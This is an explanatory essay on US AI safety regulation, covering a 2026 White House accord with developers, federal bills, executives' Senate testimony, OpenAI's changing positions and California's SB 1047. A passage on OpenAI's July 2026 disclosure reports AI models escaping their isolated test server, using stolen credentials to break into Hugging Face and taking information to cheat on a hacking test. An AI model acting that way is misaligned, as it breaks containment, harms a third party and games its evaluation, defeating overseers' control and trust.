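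Obernolte and Trahan tried again in July with the FRONTIER Act. Its national requirements increase with the size of the developer and include risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Much of this resembles the accord, but the act would be legally binding.

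Anthropic had signed the accord, but by mid-October it was circulating its own federal bill. Politico obtained the details, which appear in CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Under the bill, evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically examine developers and their models, and would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk of catastrophe. The department could then ask a federal judge to suspend the model. Developers could pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. The bill would also override some state laws, including California's. Anthropic had written in June that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law", which is consistent with the bill if the bill is strong enough. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but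 weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

Both bills would replace state duties with federal ones. If the courts or Congress removed the state laws and nothing replaced them, developers would be left with only the accord and general law. That would be the best outcome for a company that prefers voluntary commitments to binding rules.

In the autumn of 2026, neither kind of preemption looked close. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters after the signing that technological change had made the House's earlier AI report obsolete, and he called consensus "elusive". Senators left for the pre-election recess without advancing a comprehensive package, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, had just proposed a framework, not yet a bill, for federal standards and independent audits before a model's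 release. States meanwhile kept legislating. Illinois had a safety-audit law, and California passed laws that autumn creating a process to validate AI auditors, which might supply some of the detail the accord lacks.

### The case for the accord and the case against it

Trump defended self-policing partly on practical grounds, telling reporters that frontier models are "very complex" and hard for an outsider to get into. He expected law enforcement to deal with harmful uses. David Sacks, his AI adviser until early 2026, argued that new controls and outside audits now were "far better than waiting years for some international agreement" that would probably never come. Sanger, otherwise sceptical of the accord, thought Sacks was right about how long such an agreement would take. But Sacks's argument leaves out the more obvious alternative, a domestic law.

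Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, gave the accord qualified support in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026). He described it as a path towards a self-regulatory standard and "in many ways a positive step", but noted that it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, saw it as a balance between regulation and the freedom to innovate, including the freedom to develop better safety methods. The National Law Review added that detailed technical rules could soon become obsolete, whereas companies in many industries already use independent audits so that managers are not the only judges of their own controls. This is a good argument for independent audits, but it applies equally to a law that requires audits and lets the methods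 change.

Ben Buchanan, a Johns Hopkins professor who helped write the 2023 pledge, thought the government had repeated only half of the Biden administration's policy. He told Sanger that that administration had known voluntary pledges would not be enough, so it followed them with an executive order. The order led to a government institute that would set standards and test models before release. Trump revoked the order after taking office, and the institute, since renamed, has had only a small role. Buchanan said the growth in AI capabilities made it even clearer that the federal government would have to act again. He is not a neutral judge, since he worked on the pledge and has consulted for Anthropic, but his account fits what the White House wrote in 2023.

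Other critics doubted the companies' motives and incentives. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, questioned putting "so much faith in self-policing" after the summer's hacking incidents. Alex Pascal, executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, wanted legal liability, regulation and a change in the competitive race. He said the American people bear the burden of that race.

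Events in the same week supported both sides. The day before the signing, OpenAI stopped the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns. No auditor or regulator had ordered it to, so the decision is evidence that a developer can restrain itself. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI may have learned from the break-in, but only after another company had been harmed.

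Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI audits, and would profit from stricter requirements, but her objection is specific enough to check. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objected that the signatories did not define who may audit them, what counts as independence or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could have its controls assessed by the firm that designed them, or exclude its worst risks from the audit, so two companies could keep the same promise through audits of very different quality. She thought the test would come when an auditor found a serious problem and the developer disputed it or pressed to narrow the scope.

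### What followed the signing

Trump had promised to name someone to oversee the accord. On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials, chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, with Ferguson of the FTC among its leaders. It has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend a federal role in regulating it. Clayton said on 16 October that the group had agreed on "a protocol and path" for implementing the accord, according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). The group was also to consider how existing liability law might apply to AI companies.

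The missing deadlines were set on 3 December, when officials met representatives of the six signatories. The White House announced the results, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting its internal controls in place. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it "will aim to" have its independent board committee meet to review compliance.

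These dates make the accord easier to check, because a company either has an auditor on 1 January or does not. No penalty for missing them has been reported, and the announcement, as Reuters described it, did not address Desai's questions about qualifications and independence. The deadlines are also in an odd order, since a company that meets them exactly will hire its auditor a month before it must have minimum standards for the auditor to check. Companies with mature controls of their own can have the auditor examine those in the meantime, but a company without them could have an auditor with very little to examine. The Super Intelligence Force's report is due around the start of February 2027, at about the same time as the standards.

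## What executives have told legislators

Executives rarely tell legislators outright that a responsible company doesn't need binding regulation. When the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic testified to the Senate in 2023, each described his company's safety work and then asked for binding rules. In Brussels, OpenAI had described its safety work in similar terms to argue against a rule that might soon have applied to its products.

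### The Senate hearings of 2023

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that his company had spent more than six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it. Outside experts had attacked the model to find its weaknesses, and OpenAI had tested it for dangerous capabilities. Altman still said government intervention "will be critical", according to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.: Rules for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He did not offer the testing as a reason to hold off on regulation.

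Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses which rules they would write if they were in charge. Altman wanted a new agency to license any project above a certain scale of capabilities, with the power to take the licence away. He also wanted models to pass specific tests before release, such as a test of whether a model could copy itself and escape "into the wild", and audits by experts independent of both the company and the agency.

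The licensing proposal went well beyond self-regulation, but OpenAI risked little by proposing it at the time. When Senator Mazie Hirono doubted that any licensing scheme could cover such a vast technology, Altman replied that the licence was meant for the far more powerful systems that companies were heading towards, not for what existing models could do. If he was right, the case for a licence would grow stronger as models improved.

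Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, came closer to arguing from corporate culture. She described the company's AI ethics board, which oversees its internal rules for AI, and urged other companies to set up similar bodies. She did ask for legislation, but of a kind IBM calls "precision regulation", which governs particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Under it, companies would have to assess the impact of high-risk uses and tell consumers when they were dealing with a machine.

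Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether there should be an agency for AI, and Montgomery said she didn't think so. She said existing regulators already had authority in their own fields, and she did not want to slow action on present risks. Senator Chris Coons objected that those regulators lacked money and legal powers, and she agreed, which weakened her case for relying on them. Hirono pointed out that the same model can write a joke or help with election fraud, so a rule about uses gives its developer little guidance on what to do before release.

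The third witness, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, said that big technology companies' preferred plan "boils down to 'Trust us.'" This was unfair to Altman, who had just suggested licensing. But Marcus also had a point about whether good intentions last. "Missions drift," he told the senators. OpenAI had originally promised to work "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and seven years later, he said, it was largely beholden to Microsoft.

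Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, testified on 25 July, four days after his company joined the White House commitments. He said Anthropic had spent six months working with biosecurity experts to find out whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon. They found that existing models could fill in some of the difficult steps, but incompletely and unreliably. Amodei saw a substantial risk that models would be able to fill in all of them within two to three years. He said Anthropic had trained its model to be less likely to answer dangerous requests and had built systems to catch users who made them.

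Dario Amodei of Anthropic told senators that "private action is not enough," according to the transcript the Senate Judiciary Committee published as *Oversight of A.I.: Principles for Regulation* (2024). He said that even if Anthropic and other responsible developers succeeded, someone else could build a dangerous model, steal one or adapt one whose weights were public. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D.* (2023), he noted that the White House pledges committed only "some companies" to testing. He proposed legislation that would require all models to be tested during development and before release, and to meet set standards before deployment.

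He also wrote that rigorous standards might slow AI development substantially, and that this "may be a necessary outcome". Such a concession from the head of an AI company makes his testimony hard to dismiss as public relations. He acknowledged that the science of testing AI was "in its infancy", so the tests that models would have to pass under his proposal did not yet exist. He wanted Congress to fund the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, to help develop them. A year later, Anthropic cited similar uncertainty about which precautions work to argue against early enforcement in SB 1047.

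The subcommittee's chair, Senator Richard Blumenthal, called the White House commitments "unspecific and unenforceable". But he argued that since companies had agreed to security testing and transparency, these goals must be achievable without stifling innovation. Companies that cite their good practice as a reason not to legislate have to answer this argument, because the same practice is evidence that a law would be workable. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who testified beside Amodei, asked for both "real regulation and a pervasive culture of safety".

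### OpenAI and Meta in Europe

The European Union was by then much closer to a binding law. Its draft AI Act sorted AI systems by risk and placed the heaviest duties on those it classed as high-risk. In September 2022 OpenAI sent EU officials a paper on the draft. *TIME* magazine obtained the paper and reported on it in June 2023. OpenAI argued that GPT-3, its main language model at the time, was not itself high-risk, although people could put it to high-risk uses. It wanted the heavy duties to apply to such uses rather than to the model. It objected to an amendment that could have placed models like GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E in the high-risk class, citing its own safeguards against misuse.

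In its paper, OpenAI used its internal practice as a reason for a lighter rule. The version of the EU AI Act that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not treat general-purpose models as inherently high-risk, though it is difficult to know how much the paper influenced that.

The paper does not strictly contradict what Altman told the Senate eight months later. He wanted licences for future systems, and GPT-3 already existed and was much weaker than GPT-4. But the European draft had a text, a timetable and penalties, while no American licensing bill was close to passing when Altman praised the idea. A company's opposition to a rule that is close to passing probably reveals more about its preferences than its support for a hypothetical one.

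In July 2025, after the EU's AI Act had become law, Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary document that explains how developers can meet some of the Act's duties. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed it. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, objected that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act, and he sided with European businesses that wanted to delay the law. He did not cite Meta's own safety practices as a reason for refusing. The Act binds Meta whether or not it signs the code.

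### Altman's second appearance

Altman sounded different when he returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025, this time before the Commerce Committee. Senator Ted Cruz asked how harmful it would be for the United States to follow the EU in adopting a heavy-handed system of prior approval for AI, and Altman said it would be "disastrous". He thought AI standards set by NIST could be helpful, but that the industry did not need them.

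Cruz's question was loaded, since few people would say they support a "heavy-handed" system. Altman could have said that he opposed the European approach but still wanted licences for the most powerful models, but he didn't. Two years earlier, he had told senators that the reason for licensing was the power of future systems, and OpenAI's models had improved a great deal since then.

OpenAI took a similar position in its formal lobbying that spring. In March it sent the White House its proposals for a national AI plan. Chris Lehane, then the company's vice president of global affairs, suggested in an interview reported by Insurance Journal (2025) that the US AI Safety Institute could be a main point of contact for the industry. The institute could test models but had no power to block them. By August, Lehane was asking Newsom to treat companies that joined federal or European schemes as complying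 with California law.

### OpenAI's change of position in 2026

In June 2026 OpenAI proposed mandatory federal evaluation of the most capable models before public release, but argued that regulators should not decide whether a company could deploy them, according to CSO Online's *OpenAI responds to White House executive order on AI governance* (2026). Under this proposal, a developer could legally release a model that a federal tester had found dangerous, at the risk of bad publicity. The licensing agency that Altman proposed in 2023 could have blocked the release.

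Lehane (2026) set out OpenAI's position more fully on 15 July in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*. He wanted developers to publish safety frameworks and risk assessments, report serious incidents and undergo independent audits. Critical decisions, he wrote, should be made "by democratic governments, not solely by frontier labs". He also wanted federal testing to shift the emphasis towards preventing harm, rather than relying mainly on accountability afterwards. Under OpenAI's "reverse federalism" approach, states pass similar laws, which become a de facto standard that Congress can adopt nationally.

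Lehane warned of "policy creep" and a patchwork of state laws, and he thought states should leave highly technical reviews and national security risks to federal experts. So in July OpenAI supported binding rules but wanted California, New York and Illinois to stay close to the laws they had already passed.

Six days later the company disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. During an internal test of hacking ability, the models found a previously unknown flaw in a server that was supposed to keep them off the internet. They then used other flaws and stolen credentials to get into Hugging Face's systems, where they obtained information that would help them cheat on the test, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados tras el incidente*.

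SB 53 required developers to assess the risk that a model would evade oversight during internal use, but the break-in fell outside its disclosure and enforcement rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026). OpenAI revealed the incident though the law did not require it to, and a defender of voluntary practice can fairly count that in its favour. Hugging Face's chief executive drew the opposite lesson and called on 3 August for a law requiring AI companies to disclose such attacks.

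On 21 August OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53, the first major AI company to do so, according to The Next Web. It proposed requiring developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout a model's development. Its proposed definition of a serious incident was narrow, covering conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. A model that escaped onto the internet and copied itself to a rented server might not meet that definition, even though Altman had said in 2023 that models should be tested for this kind of escape.

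California's legislative session had only days left, so the request had little chance of becoming law that year. OpenAI also did not at first say publicly whether it would monitor its models in training if the amendment failed. Lehane answered on 9 September, writing that the company had expanded its monitoring of training and testing and had required an evaluation of Astra's alignment before wider internal use.

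In the same post, Lehane supported his call for more than voluntary commitments with new OpenAI research in which AI agents carried out some tasks that would take a skilled researcher several days. His criticism that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules for managing frontier risks" did not depend on any recent discovery. He wanted publicly accountable standards and independent checks to replace this "fragmented system of private governance".

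Lehane asked Congress for common tests, independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity and clear rules on reporting incidents. Under his proposal, a developer would have to notify the victim promptly in writing if its model broke into another organisation's systems during development and accessed, altered or destroyed something important there. This was broader than the August wording because it included damage as well as the loss of secrets. The notice would go to the victim, though, so the public might never hear of it. Lehane also supported federal reporting rules for other serious incidents, but OpenAI was still working out which incidents they should cover.

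The post also included a request for governments to agree on when AI development should slow or stop. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists compulsory alignment tests before deployment among OpenAI's requests, but Lehane described such a test as something OpenAI had introduced for Astra and did not explicitly ask Congress to impose it on everyone.

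### Companies that moved less

Anthropic's position changed less. Amodei asked for compulsory testing in 2023, and his company was circulating its own federal bill in October 2026. Its views on the details shifted in between, as the letters on SB 1047 show, but it did not tell Congress in that time that prior approval would be a disaster. Shepard and Eastland reported in *Anthropic's Amodei rejects open model ban, calls for testing* that Amodei also rejected a ban on open-weight models while calling for testing. This fits his 2023 proposal, which would have applied the same tests to open-weight and closed models.

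Meta signed the White House accord in September 2026, but this is weak evidence that it had come to accept binding rules. The European code, which Meta refused to sign, was guidance for complying with a law that carries fines, while the accord is not backed by any law. A company that wants to avoid legal duties could reasonably sign the accord and refuse the code.

After OpenAI temporarily paused some of its training, a Google DeepMind employee doubted that every other AI company would slow down voluntarily. The employee, one of 1,134 AI insiders who had asked Washington for a way to slow the race, thought only the leading companies were in a position to ease off, and asked, "Do you think xAI would ever slow down voluntarily?" The remark, quoted by The Next Web, is only the opinion of someone at a rival company.

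### Whether OpenAI contradicted itself

Some versions of the charge get the facts wrong. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reported that OpenAI had opposed SB 53 in 2024, but the bill it opposed that year was SB 1047. Diario TI pointed out that OpenAI's August 2025 letter to Newsom did not mention SB 53 by name, and considered the company's later request for stronger laws a change of emphasis rather than a withdrawal of documented opposition. That is technically right but a little generous to OpenAI, since the letter asked for an alternative to complying with California's own rules.

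A company can also support regulation and oppose a particular bill without contradicting itself. It might sincerely want federal licences but think that SB 1047 was badly drafted, or that a state should not be writing such a law. Similarly, people who support higher taxes often vote against particular tax bills. This defence is weaker if the company opposes every bill that has a real chance of passing, because its general support for regulation then does not help predict what it will do.

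The timing of OpenAI's endorsements gives some grounds for this suspicion. OpenAI supported SB 53 only after Newsom had signed it, according to The Next Web. The four California bills it endorsed on 9 September 2026 had already passed the legislature, so its support came too late to affect the votes. Stanciuc reported that Newsom had signed two of them the day before. The company acknowledged that it had not endorsed some of the bills earlier, and NDTV reported that it had lobbied against some. Nathan Calvin, who had followed OpenAI's conduct over SB 53, found its claim to support the law "a little funny".

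Other endorsements count for more. OpenAI supported independent audits in a pending Massachusetts bill, and in August it requested a duty that California law did not contain. Calvin welcomed that request too. He wrote that the idea that a model could be dangerous before its release was still new to policymakers, and that it helped to have OpenAI say so.

OpenAI says it changed its mind because the evidence changed, which fits the summer of 2026 fairly well. In July Lehane was warning states against policy creep. By September he was endorsing four more state bills and writing that harmonising state laws "does not mean freezing requirements in place". Between those dates, the Hugging Face break-in became public and OpenAI released a more capable model. The break-in is a plausible reason for the new attention to models in training, but it cannot explain the whole shift, since Lehane was already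 asking for compulsory audits before OpenAI disclosed it.

New evidence explains much less of the change between 2023 and 2025. Altman had argued that more powerful models would need a licence. Models became more powerful, and he then told Cruz that prior approval would be disastrous. Something other than the danger must have changed his answer, perhaps competition with China, an administration that disliked regulation, or a closer look at how licensing would work in practice. These are respectable reasons to some degree, but none of them shows that the models were safer than he had thought.

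Miles Brundage, who used to run policy research at OpenAI and now leads an institute that works on verifying AI companies' claims, criticized the industry more widely. He wrote in the *Guardian* that some of the companies now asking for regulation had been pushing to overturn most state AI laws less than a year earlier. "You can't complain about an irresponsible AI race while fighting commonsense guardrails," he argued, as The Next Web reported. Critics close to the White House suspected that the companies wanted rules that would burden smaller rivals.

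OpenAI's new position is harder to judge because the company has not committed to a particular federal bill. In July Lehane called many provisions of the Obernolte and Trahan proposal thoughtful and worthy of support. In September he urged Congress to act before it adjourned and said he expected to support legislation that "materially raises the safety bar", but he did not name a bill that would. He also left open whether a regulator should be able to refuse permission for a release, a power Altman had readily accepted in 2023.

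## The fight over California's SB 1047

In 2023 Altman asked the US Senate for an agency that could license the most powerful models. A year later OpenAI opposed a California bill that required much less. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, on 7 February 2024. Legislators amended it ten times before it reached the governor, according to the list of versions in BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*. Opponents who wrote in March and in September were therefore criticizing different texts, and some complaints continued after the clauses they addressed had been removed.

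### What the bill required

In April the bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, as well as others likely to match them, according to an analysis by California's Senate Judiciary Committee. By June it covered a new model only if the computing power used to train it also cost more than $100 million. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) put the computing threshold at roughly ten times what any existing model had used, so no product then on the market would have fallen under the bill.

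Until June, a developer could also escape most of the duties by certifying, before training, that its model would have no hazardous capabilities. Trade groups attacked this "positive safety determination" in March, and again in a letter, published by the Software & Information Industry Association, on the bill's 30 April version (SIIA (2024)). The Assembly committee accepted their argument that nobody could test a model that did not yet exist, and it abolished the exemption. This made the bill stricter, because every developer of a covered model would now need a safety plan.

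The table compares the bill as the committee proposed to amend it on 18 June with the final text of 3 September.

| Provision | 18 June 2024 | 3 September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| New models covered | More than 10²⁶ operations, costing over $100 million | The same |
| Fine-tuned models that count as new | At least 3 × 10²⁵ further operations | The same, if they also cost over $10 million |
| Standard for the safety plan | "Reasonable assurance" against an unreasonable risk of critical harm | "Reasonable care" to avoid such a risk |
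| Shutdown | Ability to halt training, the model and any derivatives the developer controls | Much the same, with regard for disruption to critical infrastructure |
| Audit | Certificate from an accredited auditor before release, from 2028 | Yearly independent audit from 2026, with no certificate |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, to the Frontier Model Division | Within 72 hours, to the Attorney General |
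| Maximum penalty | 10% of the model's development cost without labour, then 30% for later violations | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, then 30% |
| State body | Frontier Model Division under a five-member board | No division; a nine-member board approves another agency's rules |

The Frontier Model Division would have reviewed developers' yearly certificates, accredited auditors and adjusted the computing threshold from 2027. Wiener dropped the division and the penalty for perjury on 15 August, the Los Angeles Times (2024) reported. The state's Government Operations Agency would instead update the threshold and write rules for auditors. The August changes also limited civil penalties to cases of actual harm or a threat to public safety, according to Pluribus News.

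The bill centred throughout on a safety and security protocol. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), required a developer to write one before it began training. The protocol had to describe how the developer would test for an unreasonable risk of critical harm and when it would shut a model down, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the company had followed it. The developer had to publish a redacted copy and show the Attorney General the full version on request. A senior officer had to sign a yearly statement of compliance. The bill did not specify which tests to run, but it prohibited a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

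The change from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" shifted the focus from the model to the developer's conduct. A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care could have considered how good its plan was, how closely it had followed the plan, and how the plan compared with those of developers with similar models. Good practice at the leading companies would therefore have helped set the legal standard for the others.

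Halden, the invented developer that skipped its power-grid test, illustrates how enforcement would have worked. In April, before the blackout, the Attorney General could have asked a court to order Halden to comply, but could have sought a penalty only if the missing test had created an imminent threat. After the blackout, if Halden had spent $200 million on computing power, it would have faced a penalty of up to $20 million for a first violation, far less than the $700 million of damage. The Attorney General could also have sought damages, which were a larger threat to Halden than the penalty.

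The final bill protected employees and contractors who reported violations. It also required companies that rent out large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough capacity to train a covered model. It counted a model acting on its own, "other than at the request of a user", as a reportable incident if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. This definition might have covered a break-in like the one at Hugging Face in 2026.

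The Assembly passed the bill by 49 votes to 15 on 28 August, and the Senate gave final approval by 29 to 9 the next day. These counts are in two press releases from Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* and *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*.

### How much the opponents relied on good practice

Most of the corporate opponents said they shared the bill's goal. Meta endorsed the "safe and responsible development" of the most capable models, and OpenAI supported the intent behind some of the provisions. Supporting the goal doesn't show whether California needed a law. One way to judge how much each letter depends on its appeal to responsible practice is to see how much of the argument remains without it.

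Very little of OpenAI's letter of 21 August 2024, by its chief strategy officer Jason Kwon, appealed to responsible corporate culture. Kwon mentioned the White House commitments twice. He first listed them among the Biden administration's efforts on AI safety, alongside several international declarations. Later he wrote that OpenAI had "signed on to" Biden's executive order, which he said included voluntary commitments that "reinforced our existing practices". But OpenAI made its commitments in July 2023 and Biden issued the order in October, a sequence Kwon had given correctly earlier in the letter. The error makes a voluntary promise look more like a government rule than it was.

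Without those passages, Kwon could still argue that weapons risks belong with federal agencies, that states would compete with those agencies for scarce experts, and that engineers would leave California. But Congress had passed no law on frontier models, so he would not have explained what would protect the public until it did if California stood aside. The bills in Congress that he praised could not do that, because none would have obliged OpenAI to test a model. By his own description, one gave congressional backing to the US AI Safety Institute, another widened access to research resources, and a third paid for education. The voluntary commitments were the only part of his federal alternative that dealt directly with what developers did, so they mattered more to his argument than two brief mentions suggest.

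The coalition led by CalChamber mentioned the White House commitments once in its August floor alert, as evidence that its members favoured a national approach. In its 6 September veto request, CalChamber cited them instead to show that its members supported "safe and responsible innovation". Fourteen organisations signed that request, including associations of advertisers, land title companies and venture capitalists. Only sixteen companies had made the commitments by then, so "many of our members" meant sixteen at most. The coalition was relying on the reputation of a few companies to argue on behalf of thousands of others.

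Nearly everything else in the coalition's letters concerned liability, shutdown, customer checks, vague wording and the computing threshold. Some of these complaints were out of date or exaggerated. In September the coalition still objected to "unrealistic guarantees", although the bill by then required reasonable care. It also wrote that developers would be "automatically liable" for what others built from their models, but a company that spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning a model could itself become the responsible developer. The coalition had a stronger case on smaller modifications, which left responsibility with the original developer. The Assembly committee had noted OpenAI's claim that 50 to 100 training examples can begin to change a model's behaviour, which is far less fine-tuning than $10 million would buy. The committee doubted that the original developer could guarantee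 safety across all the modifications below that threshold.

Responsible practice had a larger role in the 30 August letter from CTA and the SIIA. The two trade groups wrote that leading companies were already "working closely" with the AI Safety Institute, which they called a sensible way to make frontier models safer. They also agreed with a commentator who had compared the bill to a consent order imposed on a whole industry presumed guilty. A consent order is a settlement that places a company accused of wrongdoing under supervision. The comparison explains why a careful company might resent the bill, but safety rules do not usually presume guilt. Health inspectors, for example, check restaurants they do not suspect of any violation. The letter's main objections, that nobody had standards for measuring the risks and that uncertain liability would drive developers away, did not depend on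 these passages.

Meta had made the point about standards in June, when Rob Sherman, its deputy chief privacy officer, wrote that there were "no existing benchmarks" for the safety testing that the bill contemplated. Industry and governments were working on them together, he added, according to the Washington Examiner. Representative Zoe Lofgren, whom Kwon quoted, similarly wrote that much of the bill lacked "a sound evidentiary basis", in a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats. The objection is awkward for Meta, which also relies on its own record. Weeks earlier, in Seoul, it had promised to set thresholds for severe risks and keep its models below them. If there was not yet a reliable way to test for such risks, nobody could be confident that Meta would keep that promise.

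Judging by the press coverage, Google relied least on claims of good practice. Alice Friend, its head of AI and emerging technology policy, told Assembly members in June that the bill would undercut innovation without substantially addressing known risks, according to Politico's *Big Tech and the little guy* (2024). Her argument was about the bill and did not depend on whether Google acted responsibly.

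Some opponents had no safety record to defend. LAist reported that more than 130 start-up founders and the incubator Y Combinator signed a letter warning that vague language could "kill California tech". Among prominent researchers, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, while Fei-Fei Li of Stanford opposed it.

### The reply that companies had already promised this

Supporters of the bill argued that the pledges were a reason to pass it. The Assembly committee wrote in June that the required risk assessments broadly matched "procedures these developers already claim to implement", and called them the "bare minimum" that Californians should expect. The committee probably chose the word "claim" deliberately, since it had no way to check.

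Wiener answered OpenAI's letter the same day. In a statement quoted in Cryptonewz's *OpenAI vs. California*, he said that the bill asked large laboratories to do "what they've already committed to doing", which was to test their models for catastrophic risks. He also said that Kwon had not criticised "a single provision of the bill", as PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill* reported. That is nearly right. Kwon objected to state officials enforcing the safety plans, but he did not call any of the developers' duties unreasonable. According to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024), Wiener added that the letter acknowledged the bill was implementable. That went too far, because Kwon did not address the question.

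The next day William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo (2024), in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*, made the same argument, drawing on their experience at OpenAI. They had resigned because they no longer trusted the company to develop AI safely and honestly. They wrote that AI developers, including OpenAI, had "already largely agreed" to the bill's requirements at the White House and in Seoul. In their view, the main difference was that the bill would make companies show they were keeping these commitments and hold them accountable if they were not. They also dismissed the warning that developers would leave California, noting that OpenAI had said the same about the EU's AI Act and that the bill would apply to anyone doing business in the state, wherever they were based.

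The two pledges covered testing for catastrophic risks, guarding model weights, publishing a safety framework and holding back a model whose risks stayed too high. They did not include yearly audits, a deadline for reporting incidents or a signed statement from a senior officer. Wiener's version of the claim, which mentioned only testing, was the most accurate. Saunders and Kokotajlo were right about the core of the bill, but "accountable" understates how much it would have changed. Under the Seoul commitments, a company measures its model against a threshold it sets itself, whereas under SB 1047 a court could have found the risk unreasonable even if the company's own plan allowed the release.

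Saunders and Kokotajlo thought OpenAI's opposition raised questions about the strength of its commitments. It did, but a company can fully intend to keep a promise and still not want an Attorney General to sue over what the promise meant. The opposition does rule out the claim that the bill merely duplicated existing practice, since complying would then have required little extra from OpenAI, and the company would have had much less reason to oppose it.

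### Anthropic's deterrence proposal

Anthropic took a middle position. On 23 July 2024 its state policy lead, Hank Dempsey, wrote to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee that the company would support the bill if the legislature amended it. Anthropic denied that private companies have adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks, which contradicts the central premise of the argument from corporate culture. But it also wrote that the state "should not prescribe or enforce" the content of a safety plan.

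The two positions are compatible, because Anthropic trusted developers' knowledge more than their motives. Under its deterrence model, a developer would have to publish a plan and be honest about following it, but could decide what went into it. To give developers a reason to be careful, the law would make them share liability for a catastrophe if a plan that fell short of best practice had materially contributed to it, even if someone else had misused the model.

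Anthropic wrote that the proposal should appeal to honest sceptics, who could choose not to guard against risks they did not believe in, "though they do so at their own peril". That freedom is also a weakness, because most of the peril would fall on other people. A sceptical developer could have published a plan with almost nothing in it, and the state could not have objected to its contents until a catastrophe was imminent or had already happened.

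Anthropic estimated that the August amendments brought the bill about halfway to the version it wanted. The legislature removed the Frontier Model Division, the references to perjury and a rule requiring uniform prices for computing power and AI models. It also made the quality of a developer's plan relevant to whether the developer had taken reasonable care. But it kept the 72-hour deadline for incident reports, the customer checks and the whistleblower protections for contractors, all of which Anthropic had wanted to remove or narrow.

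Amodei then wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". In the letter, Anthropic (2024) still worried that prescriptive rules could return if the Government Operations Agency issued binding requirements for auditors or the Attorney General sought court orders before any harm had occurred. Amodei thought these burdens manageable if officials showed restraint. He did not ask Newsom to sign the bill, so the letter stopped short of an endorsement.

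Amodei's letter to Newsom and Kwon's letter for OpenAI are both dated 21 August 2024. Kwon asked California to leave frontier models to the federal government, while Amodei wrote that federal action might be best in theory but that he feared Congress would not act in time.

Amodei also thought the burden of compliance was manageable for companies like his own. Two weeks later, CalChamber dismissed the amendments as changes "at the edges of the bill". Anthropic's estimate of the burden deserves more weight, because it would have had to comply and most of CalChamber's members would not. But Anthropic already had a safety framework that resembled the required plan, and a developer without one would have had more work to do.

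### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) mentioned neither the White House commitments nor the companies' own safety practices. He agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. "Safety protocols must be adopted," he wrote, and bad actors should face severe consequences that were "clear and enforceable". That position is hard to reconcile with the view that pledges were enough.

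Newsom also rejected OpenAI's main objection. He disagreed with those who thought California had no role in regulating AI's national security risks, and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act.

Newsom's first reason for the veto was that the bill selected models by cost and computing power instead of by the danger they posed. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". CalChamber had made almost the same point in letters in August and September, though that does not prove that the letters persuaded him. The criticism was partly sound, because a state agency could have changed the computing threshold from 2027, but only the legislature could have changed the $100 million threshold. A dangerous model that cost less than that to train would therefore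 have stayed outside the law. However, the obvious remedy was to cover more models, and the veto prevented the bill from covering any.

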